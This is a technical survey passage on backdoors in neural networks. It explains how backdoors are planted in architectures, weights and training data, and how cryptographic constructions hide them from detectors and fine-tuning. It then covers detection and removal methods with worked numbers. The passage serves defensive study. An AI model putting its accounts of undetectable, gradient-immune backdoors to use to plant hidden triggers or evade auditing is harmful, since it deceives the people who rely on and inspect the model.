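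Bober-Irizar and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, put the backdoor in the network's design. They added a path from input to output that detects a checkerboard pattern without using trainable weights. Retraining from scratch on new data doesn't remove the backdoor, because it isn't stored in the weights. However, anyone who reads the architecture closely enough to understand what it does can see the extra path.

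### Editing the stored weights

An attacker who can write to the memory where a network's weights are stored can plant a backdoor by changing very few bits. *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) flipped 84 bits out of the 88 million that store a ResNet-18's weights. The network then assigned 92% of CIFAR-10 test images to the target class when the trigger was present.

Attackers can also tamper with models inside phone apps, because anyone can unpack an app. In *DeepPayload*, Li and colleagues (2021) inserted a small trigger detector and a switch into compiled models without retraining them. The trigger worked 93.5% of the time, and 54 of 116 apps from Google Play were vulnerable. The attacker would still have to persuade people to install the altered app.

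### What does "undetectable" mean?

These experiments can only show that a backdoor escapes the detectors its designers tried. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors escape every efficient detector, including ones nobody has invented yet. The proofs assume that certain cryptographic problems are as hard to solve as they appear.

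In their setting, a client pays a company to train a classifier with two classes. An honest company runs an agreed training algorithm, which returns a classifier $h$. A dishonest one runs a different algorithm, which returns a classifier $\tilde{h}$ and a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly change an input so that the classifier's answer flips. The backdoor is undetectable if every detector $A$ that runs in polynomial time satisfies

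$$\left|\Pr[A(h) = 1] - \Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1]\right| \leq \text{negl}(n)$$

An output of 1 means that the detector labels the classifier as backdoored. The security parameter $n$ grows with the size of the problem, and a negligible function of $n$ eventually shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. A detector therefore gives that label about equally often to honest and backdoored classifiers. The statement describes what happens as $n$ grows, so a client can't use it to work out how large a particular network must be before detection becomes impractical.

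Goldwasser and colleagues use "black-box" and "white-box" for what the detector can see, not for what the attacker knows.

### A backdoor that queries cannot reveal

The first construction uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret signing key can compute a signature for any message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one.

The dishonest trainer adds a signature checker to an honestly trained classifier. The new classifier reads one part of each input as a message, which includes the label the attacker wants, and another part as a signature:

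$$\tilde{h}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the label in the message} & \text{if the signature is valid} \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, an attacker could store a 512-bit signature in the lowest bits of 512 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. About half of those bits would already be correct by chance, so the attacker would change about 256 values by one brightness level each.

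The backdoored classifier differs from the original only on inputs that carry a valid signature, and finding such an input without the signing key would require forging a signature. Queries therefore cannot expose the backdoor, and accuracy on clean inputs is practically unchanged. Even someone who has seen many triggered inputs cannot make new ones, because each signature is valid only for its own message. The construction works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

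Someone who has the network's weights still cannot find an input that triggers the backdoor, but might notice that the network contains a signature checker. The guarantee of undetectability therefore covers only detectors that can query the network but not inspect its weights.

Fine-tuning may not help the client either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that any network built from units that output 0 or 1 can be made immune to gradient descent. The attacker runs three copies of the network and takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, or shifts the vote's threshold slightly, so the output stays the same. The gradient is therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves the weights unchanged. A client who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that the weights weren't changing, so this trick is not hidden.

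### A backdoor that stays hidden with the weights in view

The white-box construction applies to a simpler kind of model, which learns from random Fourier features. It has one hidden layer of cosines:

$$h(x) = \text{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i)\big)\right)$$

Here $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries of $g_i$ and $x$. The trainer draws the vectors $g_i$ from a Gaussian distribution and the shifts $b_i$ at random, then trains only the output weights $w_i$.

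The dishonest trainer picks a secret key $k$ and draws each $g_i$ from a slightly altered distribution, so that $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is always very close to a whole number plus one half. To use the backdoor, they add $k$ to the input. Suppose that $\langle g_i, x\rangle + b_i$ is 0.1 and $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ is 3.5. Adding $k$ changes the cosine from $\cos(2\pi \times 0.1) = 0.81$ to $\cos(2\pi \times 3.6) = -0.81$. The same happens to every feature, so the sum changes sign and the answer flips, unless the input was extremely close to the decision boundary.

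The altered vectors are known as "Gaussian pancakes" because they lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the direction of the key. In every other direction they look like ordinary Gaussian noise. Anyone who knew the key's direction would see the layers immediately, but telling the vectors from ordinary Gaussian noise without it amounts to solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). An efficient way to solve CLWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding nearly shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The theorem assumes that no such algorithm exists.

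The proof shows that any successful detector could be used to solve that problem. Suppose someone receives a set of vectors and wants to know whether they are Gaussian or pancakes. They use the vectors as the $g_i$, train the output weights on any data, and run the detector on the resulting classifier. The vectors are pancakes if the detector finds a backdoor and Gaussian otherwise.

The dishonest trainer uses the client's data and the agreed algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers. Proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data would therefore not rule out a backdoor, unless it also covered the source of the randomness.

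The paper gives a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. It makes the weights vary slightly more than they should along a hidden direction that involves only a few inputs. Finding such a direction is the sparse PCA problem, which is hard if a conjecture about finding hidden groups in random graphs is true. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that this guarantee is weaker, because a detector's advantage shrinks towards zero but is not negligible in the cryptographic sense.

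### What the theorems leave out

Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs are narrower than their conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. Their construction for arbitrary classifiers may be visible in the weights, and those that hide from white-box detectors apply to networks whose hidden layer is random and untrained. The paper leaves open whether the backdoors in these networks could survive further gradient descent. They are also easy to copy, since anyone who sees an input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get the key.

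The key in the Fourier construction changes few input values, but it changes each by 2 units (root mean square). That is twice the range of a pixel scaled from 0 to 1, so the change is small only if the inputs have a much larger scale. Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, note that the construction assumes the inputs stay meaningful after the key is added.

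A hidden key might also give its owner no advantage over other attackers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that for the Fourier construction, an efficient attacker without the key can do better than the key's owner. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable still holds, but the backdoor adds little to the danger from ordinary adversarial examples.

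### From theory to working networks

Collins and colleagues built the Fourier backdoor using only two standard Python numerical libraries, which shows that the attack needs no special cryptographic software. Their statistical tests found no difference from clean models, but this adds little evidence of undetectability, which depends on the hardness of the lattice problem. Most of their results also used an approximate method for drawing the vectors, although they derived an exact one.

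*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), by Kalavasis and colleagues, extends white-box undetectability to a much wider class of networks using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program's code to hide how it works. But this obfuscation is far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues add that even the networks without a backdoor must contain obfuscated circuits in this scheme, so they don't resemble ordinary networks.

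In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) applied the sparse PCA idea to pretrained image classifiers. They optimised a trigger that shifts the encoder's features along a secret direction, then edited the fully connected layers so that this shift leads the model to predict the target class. They also added Gaussian noise to the edited weights. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 93.5% for a ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a small vision transformer. Three published detectors were right 56% of the time on average (an advantage of 0.12), which is little better than guessing.

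The proof compares the backdoored model with the original model plus noise, not with the original. Eggen and colleagues object that normal training would not produce such a noisy model. Choudhary and colleagues had already argued that the noisy model gives the same answers as the original, so a sound detector must pass it as clean. That is a fair argument against detectors that may never reject a harmless model, but a model library could refuse weights with unexplained noise. Clean accuracy also fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a user who knew the original's accuracy could notice the drop without solving any hard problem.

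Eggen and colleagues plant a backdoor by amplifying a direction that the network has already learned. They find the direction that best separates a source class from the target class in the network's features, strengthen it in one layer, and optimise a trigger that shifts an image's features along it. The attack worked on a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer and withstood five defences, but the claim that it is undetectable is a conjecture.

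Bogdanov and colleagues proved that a backdoor can stay hidden even from detectors with unlimited computing power. Their proof covers deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ whole-number inputs into $m$ values, and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. The trainer picks a secret vector $z$ and draws the matrix so that it maps $z$ almost to zero. Adding $z$ to any input then barely changes the output, and under lattice assumptions nobody else can find two inputs that give such similar outputs.

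For a layer that compresses $n$ inputs into $m$ values, a detector's advantage in telling a backdoored model from a clean one is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 inputs and 100 values, that is roughly 0.1, so the models are hard to tell apart but not perfectly alike. The key lets its owner make two different inputs look the same to the network, but not choose their label. Producing such a pair could also serve as proof of who trained the network.

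### Could poisoned data achieve the same?

All of these constructions need control over the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker can't use false labels alone to plant a backdoor whose trigger rule is cryptographically hard to recover. The victim's network can learn the rule only if ordinary training can learn it from the attacker's labelled examples, and in that case a defender with equally many examples can learn it by running the same training.

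The defender in this argument already has a representative sample of inputs, correctly marked as having the trigger or not, which is often the hardest thing to get. The theorem covers recovering the rule but not detecting that a backdoor exists. It also doesn't cover poisoned images that the attacker has optimised, as in many clean-label attacks.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily permanent. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves propose a form of randomised smoothing, which neutralises triggers that are small compared with the noise. But an attacker who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger.

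Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out that an attacker can corrupt a classifier's answers everywhere near a chosen input, so querying the classifier at nearby points is unsafe. Their defence queries random points far from the input and uses the results to work out the answer for that input.

The simplest example is a program that adds numbers modulo $n$ but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To compute $x + y$, one picks a random number $u$, uses the program to compute $x + u$ and $y - u$, and then uses it again to add the results, which cancels out $u$. Each of the three calls has about a 15% chance of error, so the answer is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, without identifying the bad inputs.

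The same idea works for models that predict a number, if the true values are close to a linear function of the inputs:

1. Take the input $x^*$ whose value the user wants.
2. Draw two random points that lie on a straight line with $x^*$, in such a way that each point on its own is spread evenly over the whole input region.
3. Ask the model for its predictions at both points, and extend the line through them to $x^*$.
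4. Repeat, and take the median.

The model is accurate on most inputs, so randomly chosen points rarely include the corrupted ones. The number of queries doesn't depend on the number of inputs, and the method needs no labelled data. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend the method to polynomials. For certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, including small decision trees, they also give a method that produces a whole clean model. In each case, they prove that the result is essentially the same whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor.

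These guarantees hold however the attacker built the backdoor, but they require strong assumptions about the task. The user must know that the true answers follow one of these simple forms, and the inputs must be evenly distributed over a known region. Photographs and their labels are not known to fit either condition. The basic linear method also magnifies errors: for inputs with 3,072 values each, the original model's error on most inputs must be about 61,000 times smaller than the error the method guarantees.

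## How can a backdoor be detected?

A defender can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the finished model, or in the inputs the model receives in use. A company that trained its own network has the data, but someone who downloaded a network may have only the weights, or just a program that returns answers. Some cryptographic backdoors evade every efficient detector under standard assumptions, but most published attacks leave traces that a defender can measure.

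### Outliers in the training data

After a dirty-label attack, the images labelled "truck" are mostly real trucks, plus a smaller group of other objects with the trigger. The network learns to respond strongly to the trigger, so the two groups can be far apart in its internal features even when their pixels overlap. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this to clean a poisoned dataset:

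1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, record the features φ(x) that a late layer computes from each image, and subtract the class average, $\bar\phi$.
3. Find the direction $v$ in which these centred features vary most (their top singular vector).
4. Score each image by its squared distance from the average in that direction, $\big((\phi(x_i)-\bar\phi)\cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, and train a new network from scratch on the rest. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects.

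Suppose the clean features have a variance of 1 in every direction, and 10% of the class is poisoned and shifted by 10 units in one direction. The variance in that direction rises to $1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 10^2 = 10$, so $v$ points along the shift. The class average moves by 1 unit, which gives clean images a mean score of 2 and poisoned ones a mean score of 82.

The method comes with a guarantee if the poisoned and clean groups are far enough apart. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction, the squared distance between the group averages must be at least 6σ²/ε. The distance itself must then be at least 7.7σ when 10% is poisoned and 24.5σ when 1% is, so small amounts of poison are harder to find.

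Tran and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000. The trigger was a single coloured pixel or a small X or L. Across the 16 runs in their main table, the method missed at most 57 poisoned images when 250 were added and at most 7 when 500 were added. After retraining, the attack success rate was always within 1 percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The method did not work when the same calculation was applied to raw pixels.

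*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to separate poisoned examples from clean ones using the network's activations. A backdoored network may label both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as speed-limit signs, but it labels the first by its content and the second by the sticker, so their activations should differ. The defender takes the last hidden layer's activations for all the examples in a class, compresses them to a few dimensions, and splits them into two clusters with the k-means algorithm. On handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, poisoned and clean examples ended up in different clusters over 99% of the time.

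K-means always returns two clusters, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, which makes a small cluster suspicious. A slower but more direct check is to train a new network without the suspect cluster and have it classify the removed images. If it classifies most of the images labelled as speed-limit signs as stop signs, the cluster is probably poisoned.

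Neither method needs any trusted data, and both remain in use. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), for example, describes a defence for training shared among many participants, in which each participant computes spectral scores on their own data. But both methods depend on poisoned images having separable features, and attacks designed to avoid that separation weaken them considerably. Saha and colleagues tested spectral signatures on their hidden-trigger attack, with 100 poisoned images among 800 clean ones. They specified which class was poisoned and let the defence flag 135 images. It found no poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half of them in its best case.

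### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

A defender without the training data can search for the trigger itself. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class. Changing a few pixels is enough to send any image there, while sending every image to another class should take a much larger change. For each class $t$, their method looks for a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$ that minimise

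$$\sum_x L\big((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta,\; t\big) + \lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Where it is 1, the pattern replaces the image, and where it is 0, the image is unchanged (⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication). The first term falls as more images end up in class $t$, and the second penalises large masks. The search adjusts λ as it runs, so that the trigger works on over 99% of a set of clean images.

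This gives one mask size per class. Suppose that for a ten-class network they are 82, 88, 90, 92, 95, 98, 100, 104, 110 and 21. The outlier test has three steps:

1. The median size is 93.5.
2. The distances from the median range from 1.5 to 72.5, and their own median is 6. Multiplying by 1.4826, which makes the figure comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, gives 8.9.
3. The last class is 72.5 below the median, so its anomaly index is 72.5 / 8.9, or about 8.1.

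The usual threshold is 2, so the test flags the last class as the target of a backdoor. The next smallest mask, 82, has an index of only 1.3. Unusually large masks don't count as suspicious.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks and their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every backdoored network and below 2 for every clean one. The method found the right target class each time, but it also wrongly flagged 23 other classes in a face-recognition network with 1,283 people. Checking that network took 5.2 hours on one GPU, or 1.3 hours when they stopped the search early for classes that looked harmless.

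The reconstructed trigger isn't always the attacker's. For one network with a square trigger covering 3,481 pixels, the search found a mask of size 311 in a different part of the image. The mask worked because the attack had tied the backdoor to particular internal units, which other patterns could also activate.

The method can miss backdoors whose triggers are not small and fixed. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that searching for a static patch misses triggers such as a change of artistic style. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), a trigger that resembles a natural reflection can have a large mask even if the search reconstructs it correctly. If the backdoor affects images from only one class, there may be no small mask that works on all the others. If every class is the target for some other class, many masks are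 small, so none is an outlier. The method can also flag a clean class that has a small universal perturbation that works like a trigger.

### Learning from examples of backdoored models

Another approach is to train a detector on a collection of networks, some clean and some backdoored. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Litmus Patterns*, optimised a few artificial images so that a network's outputs on them reveal whether it has a backdoor. Checking a new network then takes only a few forward passes. Another detector, MNTD, also trains its own clean and backdoored networks and learns to tell them apart.

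Public contests have supplied collections of clean and backdoored models. In TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, NIST provided such models to teams and scored their detectors on unseen ones. The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, received 39 submissions. The best submission used a classifier trained on the parameters of 1,000 networks provided by the organisers.

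A detector of this kind learns to recognise the attacks in its collection, so it may miss a new attack that looks different. In *DeBackdoor*, Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) attribute MNTD's weaker results on the contest's networks to the differences between those networks and the ones it had trained on. Building the collection also takes a lot of computation, since each example is a whole trained network.

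### Checking inputs at run time

Once a model is in use, the defender may get to see the real trigger. STRIP uses the fact that a strong trigger overrides everything else in the image. It overlays the incoming image with several clean ones and looks at how much the predictions vary. The measure is the average entropy of the class probabilities over the $N$ overlaid copies:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i p_i^{(n)} \log_2 p_i^{(n)}$$

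STRIP overlays copies of an input image with other images and rejects the input if the entropy of the classifier's predictions is below a threshold set on clean data. For an ordinary cat photograph overlaid with a frog, the classifier might give 40% "cat", 30% "frog" and 30% "dog", an entropy of 1.57 bits. If the photograph has a trigger for "truck", the classifier might still give each copy 99% "truck" and 1% for another class, an entropy of 0.08 bits.

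SCALE-UP multiplies all the pixel values by 2, 3, 4 and so on, capping them at 255, and checks how often the label stays the same. A mid-grey value of 100 becomes 200 and then 255, so most photographs soon wash out, but a trigger such as a white square stays white. If the label rarely changes, the image probably contains a trigger.

Both tests can wrongly flag an image that the model classifies very confidently, or miss a trigger that the overlay or scaling destroys. Overlaying is also a poor test for a backdoor that affects only one source class, because such a backdoor needs content from that class as well as the trigger, and the overlay may hide that content. Even when the tests work, they reveal a backdoor only once an attacker uses it. Popovic and colleagues argue that the developer of a safety-critical system can't wait until a user is attacked to find out.

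### A search with only a few clean images

DeBackdoor is for a developer who has a few clean images and a model they can run but not inspect. If the model has a backdoor, then by definition some trigger must have a high attack success rate. The developer chooses a family of triggers, such as patches, blended patterns or warps, and the program searches that family for a trigger that succeeds often, repeating the search for each possible target class.

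The attack success rate is awkward to search on, because a slightly better trigger often changes no labels at all. DeBackdoor therefore uses a smoothed version. For each image, let δ be the target class's score minus the highest other score. The smoothed rate is the average over $b$ images of a value between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_x \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda\delta(x)}}$$

With λ = 1, a change to the trigger that narrows the target's deficit from 2 to 1 raises an image's value from 0.12 to 0.27, even though the label stays the same. The search starts from a random trigger and makes small random changes. It keeps changes that help and sometimes keeps one that doesn't, to escape local maxima, but does so less often as the search goes on. With 32 images and 10,000 steps, the search took about a minute or less per class.

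The table shows the share of backdoored CIFAR-10 networks that four methods detected, with false-positive rates of at most 5%. FreeEagle needs no images. It optimises artificial internal features for each class and checks them for anomalies. Most of the figures for the three older methods come from the paper that introduced FreeEagle.

| Method | Patch, any source class | Blended pattern, any source class | Colour filter, any source class | Patch, one source class |
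|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 90% | 70% | 13% | 7% |
| STRIP | 89% | 92% | 10% | 0% |
| FreeEagle | 98% | 73% | 85% | 71% |
| DeBackdoor | 100% | 90% | 100% | 88% |

Popovic and colleagues also ran DeBackdoor on 2,000 networks from the NeurIPS contest, where it beat all 39 submissions. Its one clear weakness there was on MNIST, where some triggers covered 10 by 10 pixels of a 28 by 28 pixel image. A patch that large can turn one digit into another, so the search also found "triggers" for clean networks.

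Choosing a threshold may be harder than these results suggest. For the warping attack WaNet, Popovic and colleagues flag a model if the smoothed rate exceeds 95%. For LIRA, an attack that uses faint learned noise, they report perfect separation between clean and backdoored networks, but the average rate for backdoored networks was below 95% in four of six settings and as low as 59% in one. A developer who didn't know which attack to expect could easily set the threshold too high. The search can also miss a trigger that doesn't resemble any of the families it covers.

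### Detectors that take milliseconds

A site that hosts thousands of models can't spend hours checking each one. In May 2026, two teams with some members in common each published a much faster detector. The detectors examine only the end of the network and need no images. Both teams assume that planting a backdoor enlarges the region of feature space that the network assigns to the target class.

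*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents HTell, which feeds random feature vectors straight into a network's final layers and averages the probability that each class receives. In a clean ten-class network the averages should be fairly even, so if one class gets far more than its share, HTell reports it as the target. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents DFBScanner, which works without running the network. It computes up to 62 statistics from each class's weights and bias in the last layer, such as their mean and length, and compares the resulting profile with that of clean networks.

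| | HTell | DFBScanner |
|---|---|---|
| Networks used to set it up | 485 backdoored, 85 clean | 864 backdoored, 160 clean |
| Networks in the main test | 4,850 backdoored, 426 clean | 4,320 backdoored, 382 clean |
| Backdoored networks detected | 99.03% | 97.22% |
| Clean networks flagged | 2.11% | 4.19% |
| Average time per network | 12.7 milliseconds | about 1 millisecond |
| Detected after the attacker froze the final layers, CIFAR-10 | 10.7% | 11.7% |
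| Detected after the attacker froze the final layers, GTSRB (traffic signs) | 5.0% | 2.5% |

The 0.95% false-positive rate in the DFBScanner paper's abstract comes from a smaller test. Both papers call their methods "data-free". The methods need no images, but the defender still needs hundreds of trained networks to choose the settings. Looking for outliers may avoid part of this requirement. When the DFBScanner team tried this on a mostly clean collection with a few backdoored networks mixed in, without setting a threshold in advance, they found 51 of 54 with no false alarms.

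False alarms would be a serious problem on a large site. Suppose 100 of a site's 100,000 models have backdoors. HTell would catch about 99 of them, but with a false-positive rate of 2.11%, it would also flag about 2,100 clean models. Fewer than one in twenty flagged models would have a backdoor. HTell could still help choose which models to check with a slower method.

HTell's basic rule also works only when a single target class stands out. For clean-label attacks and backdoors with many target classes, Yu, Yin and colleagues instead compared each network's whole response profile with the average for clean networks. This version detected 86 of 88 networks with clean-label backdoors and wrongly flagged 3 of 30 clean ones.

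Older detectors did much worse in these tests than in their own papers. FreeEagle, for example, detected 26% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks in the HTell comparison and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones, though the attacks were more varied than those in the earlier table. The new detectors' accuracy may drop similarly when other researchers test them on other networks.

The attack in the last two rows of the table is more worrying because it is simple. The attacker trains a clean network, freezes its final layers, and plants the backdoor by retraining only the earlier ones. In the HTell tests, this lowered clean accuracy by less than 1 percentage point. Moving HTell's random probes one block earlier raised detection to 92.1% on CIFAR-10 and 89.3% on GTSRB. An attacker who expected that could try freezing the extra block too, but the HTell tests did not cover this.

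## Can a backdoor be prevented or removed?

A defender who suspects a backdoor can discard the network, but the data for training a new one may be poisoned too. Some methods can train a network on suspect data without teaching it the backdoor, and others can prove that a few poisoned images cannot change an answer. Someone who has only the finished network can try to repair it. The best-known repair methods all need some clean data, although *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* lists it as optional for repair.

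### Unlearning what the network learns too fast

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues tested nine attacks separately, each time training a network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. For every attack, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster than the loss on clean ones, and for six attacks it was almost zero after two epochs. A trigger is a simpler cue than the varied shapes of cats and trucks, so a network learns it first.

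Simply deleting the images with the lowest loss doesn't work well. Some poisoned images still have a high loss at that point, and a few attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 images. Li and colleagues' method, ABL, therefore uses the images it catches to undo the backdoor:

1. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, replace each image's loss $L$ with $\text{sign}(L-\gamma)\,L$, where γ is 0.5. Training lowers a loss above 0.5 as usual but pushes a loss below 0.5 back up. Clean images stay near the threshold, while many poisoned ones fall through it.
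2. Set aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss.
3. For the other 80 epochs, lower the loss on the remaining 99% and raise it on the images set aside.

If 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned, step 2 catches at most 500 of them. This can be enough because all the poisoned images share one target class, so raising the loss on those 500 weakens the same link between the trigger and the target class that the other 4,500 strengthen.

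Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, anti-backdoor learning (ABL) cut the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 7.7%, with an accuracy of 84.8% on clean images. Part of the drop may come from random cropping and flipping, which can weaken triggers. Li and colleagues used both with every defence but not for the undefended networks. ABL did worse against triggers that blend into the whole picture, leaving a success rate of 16.2% for one blended pattern. When the researchers poisoned 70% of the data, two of four attacks still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

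### Learning features without labels

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, kept the labels out of the first stage of training, so that the network could not link a trigger to a false label there:

1. Remove all the labels and train the feature layers by self-supervised learning, which teaches a network to give similar features to differently cropped and recoloured copies of the same image.
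2. Freeze these layers and train the final layers on all the images with their labels. Keep the half of the images with the lowest loss as trusted.
3. Remove the labels from the other half, and fine-tune the whole network on both halves with a method that can learn from unlabelled images.

After the first stage, an image of a cat with a trigger is close to other cat images in feature space, so its false label "truck" looks like an ordinary labelling mistake and gets a high loss in the second stage. When Huang and colleagues trained the feature layers with labels instead, the attack success rate stayed above 98%. When they stopped after the second stage, the success rate was 5% to 7%, but clean accuracy was only about 82%. The full method brought the success rate below 2% for all the attacks they tried on CIFAR-10, but reduced clean accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points.

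Huang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knew the network's design, had all the clean data, and could change every pixel to make poisoned images form their own cluster in the first stage. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time without the defence and 1.0% with it. They think this is probably because the trigger was fitted to the attacker's own copy of the feature layers, and the defender's copy started from different random weights. They did not test a trigger fitted to many copies at once, which an attacker could try.

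Self-supervised learning can itself be backdoored, which is a larger concern. Huang and colleagues left such attacks out because they believed the attacker would need to control the training process. But *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites several attacks that only add poisoned images to the training data.

Another approach is to train a network to recognise poisoned images as well as possible. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) describes a method that makes a backdoored network forget the clean images it has identified and retrains it on the rest, so that it separates poisoned images from clean ones more sharply. Like the other two methods, it needs no additional clean data.

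### Outvoting the poison

None of these methods comes with a guarantee. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtained one by splitting the training set into separate groups, training one network on each, and letting the networks vote. Each image is assigned to a group based only on its own content, such as the sum of its pixel values, so adding or deleting one image affects only one group and changes at most one vote.

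Suppose 50 networks classify a picture, with 30 votes for "cat", 11 for "truck" and 9 for other classes. Each network that the attacker controls can move one vote from "cat" to "truck", which shrinks the lead of 19 by two. After nine such changes the vote is 21 to 20 and the answer is still "cat". A tenth could make it "truck". In general, if the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, the answer withstands

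$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2} \right\rfloor$$

added or deleted images, or one fewer in some cases where a tie would go to the runner-up. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because it may remove the image from one group and add the new version to another. The vote in the example therefore withstands nine added images but only four altered ones.

This also covers backdoors, because the defender can apply the same count to the votes on a picture with a trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this works only if the trigger does not already fool networks trained on clean data.

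With more groups, an attacker must overturn more votes, but each network learns from fewer images. The table gives the number of added or deleted training images that the classifier provably withstands on at least half of the test images.

| Dataset | Networks | Clean accuracy of one network | Clean accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
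| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |

On CIFAR-10 the guarantee is too small to cover even the attacks that alter the fewest images. Zeng and colleagues' Narcissus trigger needed 25 altered images, which count as 50 changes. The defence may withstand more changes than it guarantees, but it greatly reduces the classifier's accuracy.

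The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. Each network can then learn features from all the images without using their labels, and use only its own group's labels for the final step. With 1,000 networks, the guarantee covered up to 392 false labels for half of the CIFAR-10 test images, and clean accuracy was 89.0%. But a backdoor attacker also changes pixels, so this version does not cover backdoor attacks.

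Researchers have since improved on the basic vote. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each image in several networks in a way that gives stronger guarantees. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) drops the assumption that one false label is enough to flip a network's vote, and uses information from inside each network instead. With this method and robust networks, a few large groups gave better guarantees than many small ones. But the exact calculation requires very wide networks and covers only false labels. Room for further improvement may be limited. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided each network learns as efficiently as possible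 from its data.

*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines voting with randomised smoothing. Each network trains on a small random sample of images with added noise, and the test image gets noise too. If 1% of the data is poisoned and each sample has 100 images, about 37% of the samples contain no poison, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. The noise reduces the effect of the poison in the other samples.

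On a two-class version of MNIST (1s and 7s), they certified more than 45% of test images with 2% of the training data poisoned. An earlier method that adds noise without sampling certified practically nothing beyond 0.5%. This is progress, but a classifier that ignored its input and always answered "1" would have a certified accuracy of about 50% on this task. The certificate also covers only L2 changes of at most 1 to each poisoned image and to the test image when the trigger is added. Turning one pixel from black to white is within that limit, but adding a white 3-by-3-pixel square to a black background is a change of 3. The MNIST experiments required training 10,000 networks.

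### Repairing a finished network

Someone who downloads a network can't change how it was trained. The simplest repair is fine-tuning, which means training it a little longer on clean images. This often fails because the network already classifies clean images well, so the loss and its gradients are small and the weights that detect the trigger barely change.

Four better-known methods try to reach those weights more directly:

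- Fine-pruning, from 2018, runs clean images through the network, removes the units that respond least, and then fine-tunes. The idea is that units which stay quiet on clean images may be there for the trigger. It fails if the backdoor uses units that clean images also activate.
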